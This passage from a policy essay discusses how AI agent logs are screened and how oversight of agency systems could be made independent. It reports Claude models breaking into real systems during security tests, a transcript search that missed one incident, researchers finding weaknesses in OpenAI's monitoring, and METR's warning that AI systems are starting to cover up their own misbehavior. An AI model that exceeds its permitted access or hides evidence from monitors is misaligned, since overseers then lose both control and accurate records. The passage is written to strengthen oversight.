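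Reviewers also need software to search large logs, and the search can miss things. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in July 2026. The search had missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff found these transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, in August while gathering material for METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

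Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious. One person reading a transcript a minute would have needed about 4,000 working years to read all 481 million, so AI screening is unavoidable at this scale. But the missed transcripts show that the initial choice of what to search can matter as much as the search itself. Those transcripts were discovered because the company was preparing records for an outsider.

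People can find weaknesses in monitoring systems too. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and discovered new vulnerabilities. METR has also warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehavior. If an agency used the same model to do the work and screen the log, the model might miss the same problems in both roles. Overseers could guard against this by reading a random sample of the entries it had marked harmless.

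Reviewers would also need to understand what they read. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. A legislator with an hour in a reading room is unlikely to do better without help from specialists.

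### Who controls the machines

The Senate's investigation of CIA interrogations shows the risk of letting an agency run the system its overseers use. Committee staff read the agency's files on a network in a building the CIA had leased. Senator Dianne Feinstein told the Senate in March 2014 that the CIA had removed about 870 documents or pages from the network in February 2010, and about 50 more that May, after giving staff access to them. In July 2014 the agency's inspector general found that five CIA employees had improperly accessed the committee's part of the network. A CIA-appointed review board recommended no discipline, partly because the CIA and the committee had never clearly agreed how to handle a suspected security breach.

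Lodged hashes would have helped prove that documents had disappeared, but recovering them would have required a copy held outside the agency. The agency's software could encrypt each log entry when writing it and send a duplicate to an independent custodian, such as the Government Accountability Office. The custodian could not read the duplicates, the agency could not delete them, and overseers holding enough shares of the key could open them without the agency's permission. Tulsi Gabbard's office could delay a complaint for months because delivery depended on its instructions, and this arrangement would remove that kind of control.

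The duplicates would give foreign intelligence services another target, and keeping the copies safe would depend on the encryption and on how carefully the overseers guarded their shares. Presidents would probably also object that the Constitution gives them control over classified information. A president who accepted the arrangement would still run the agency that writes the log, so someone independent would have to inspect the logging software before its first use and after every update.
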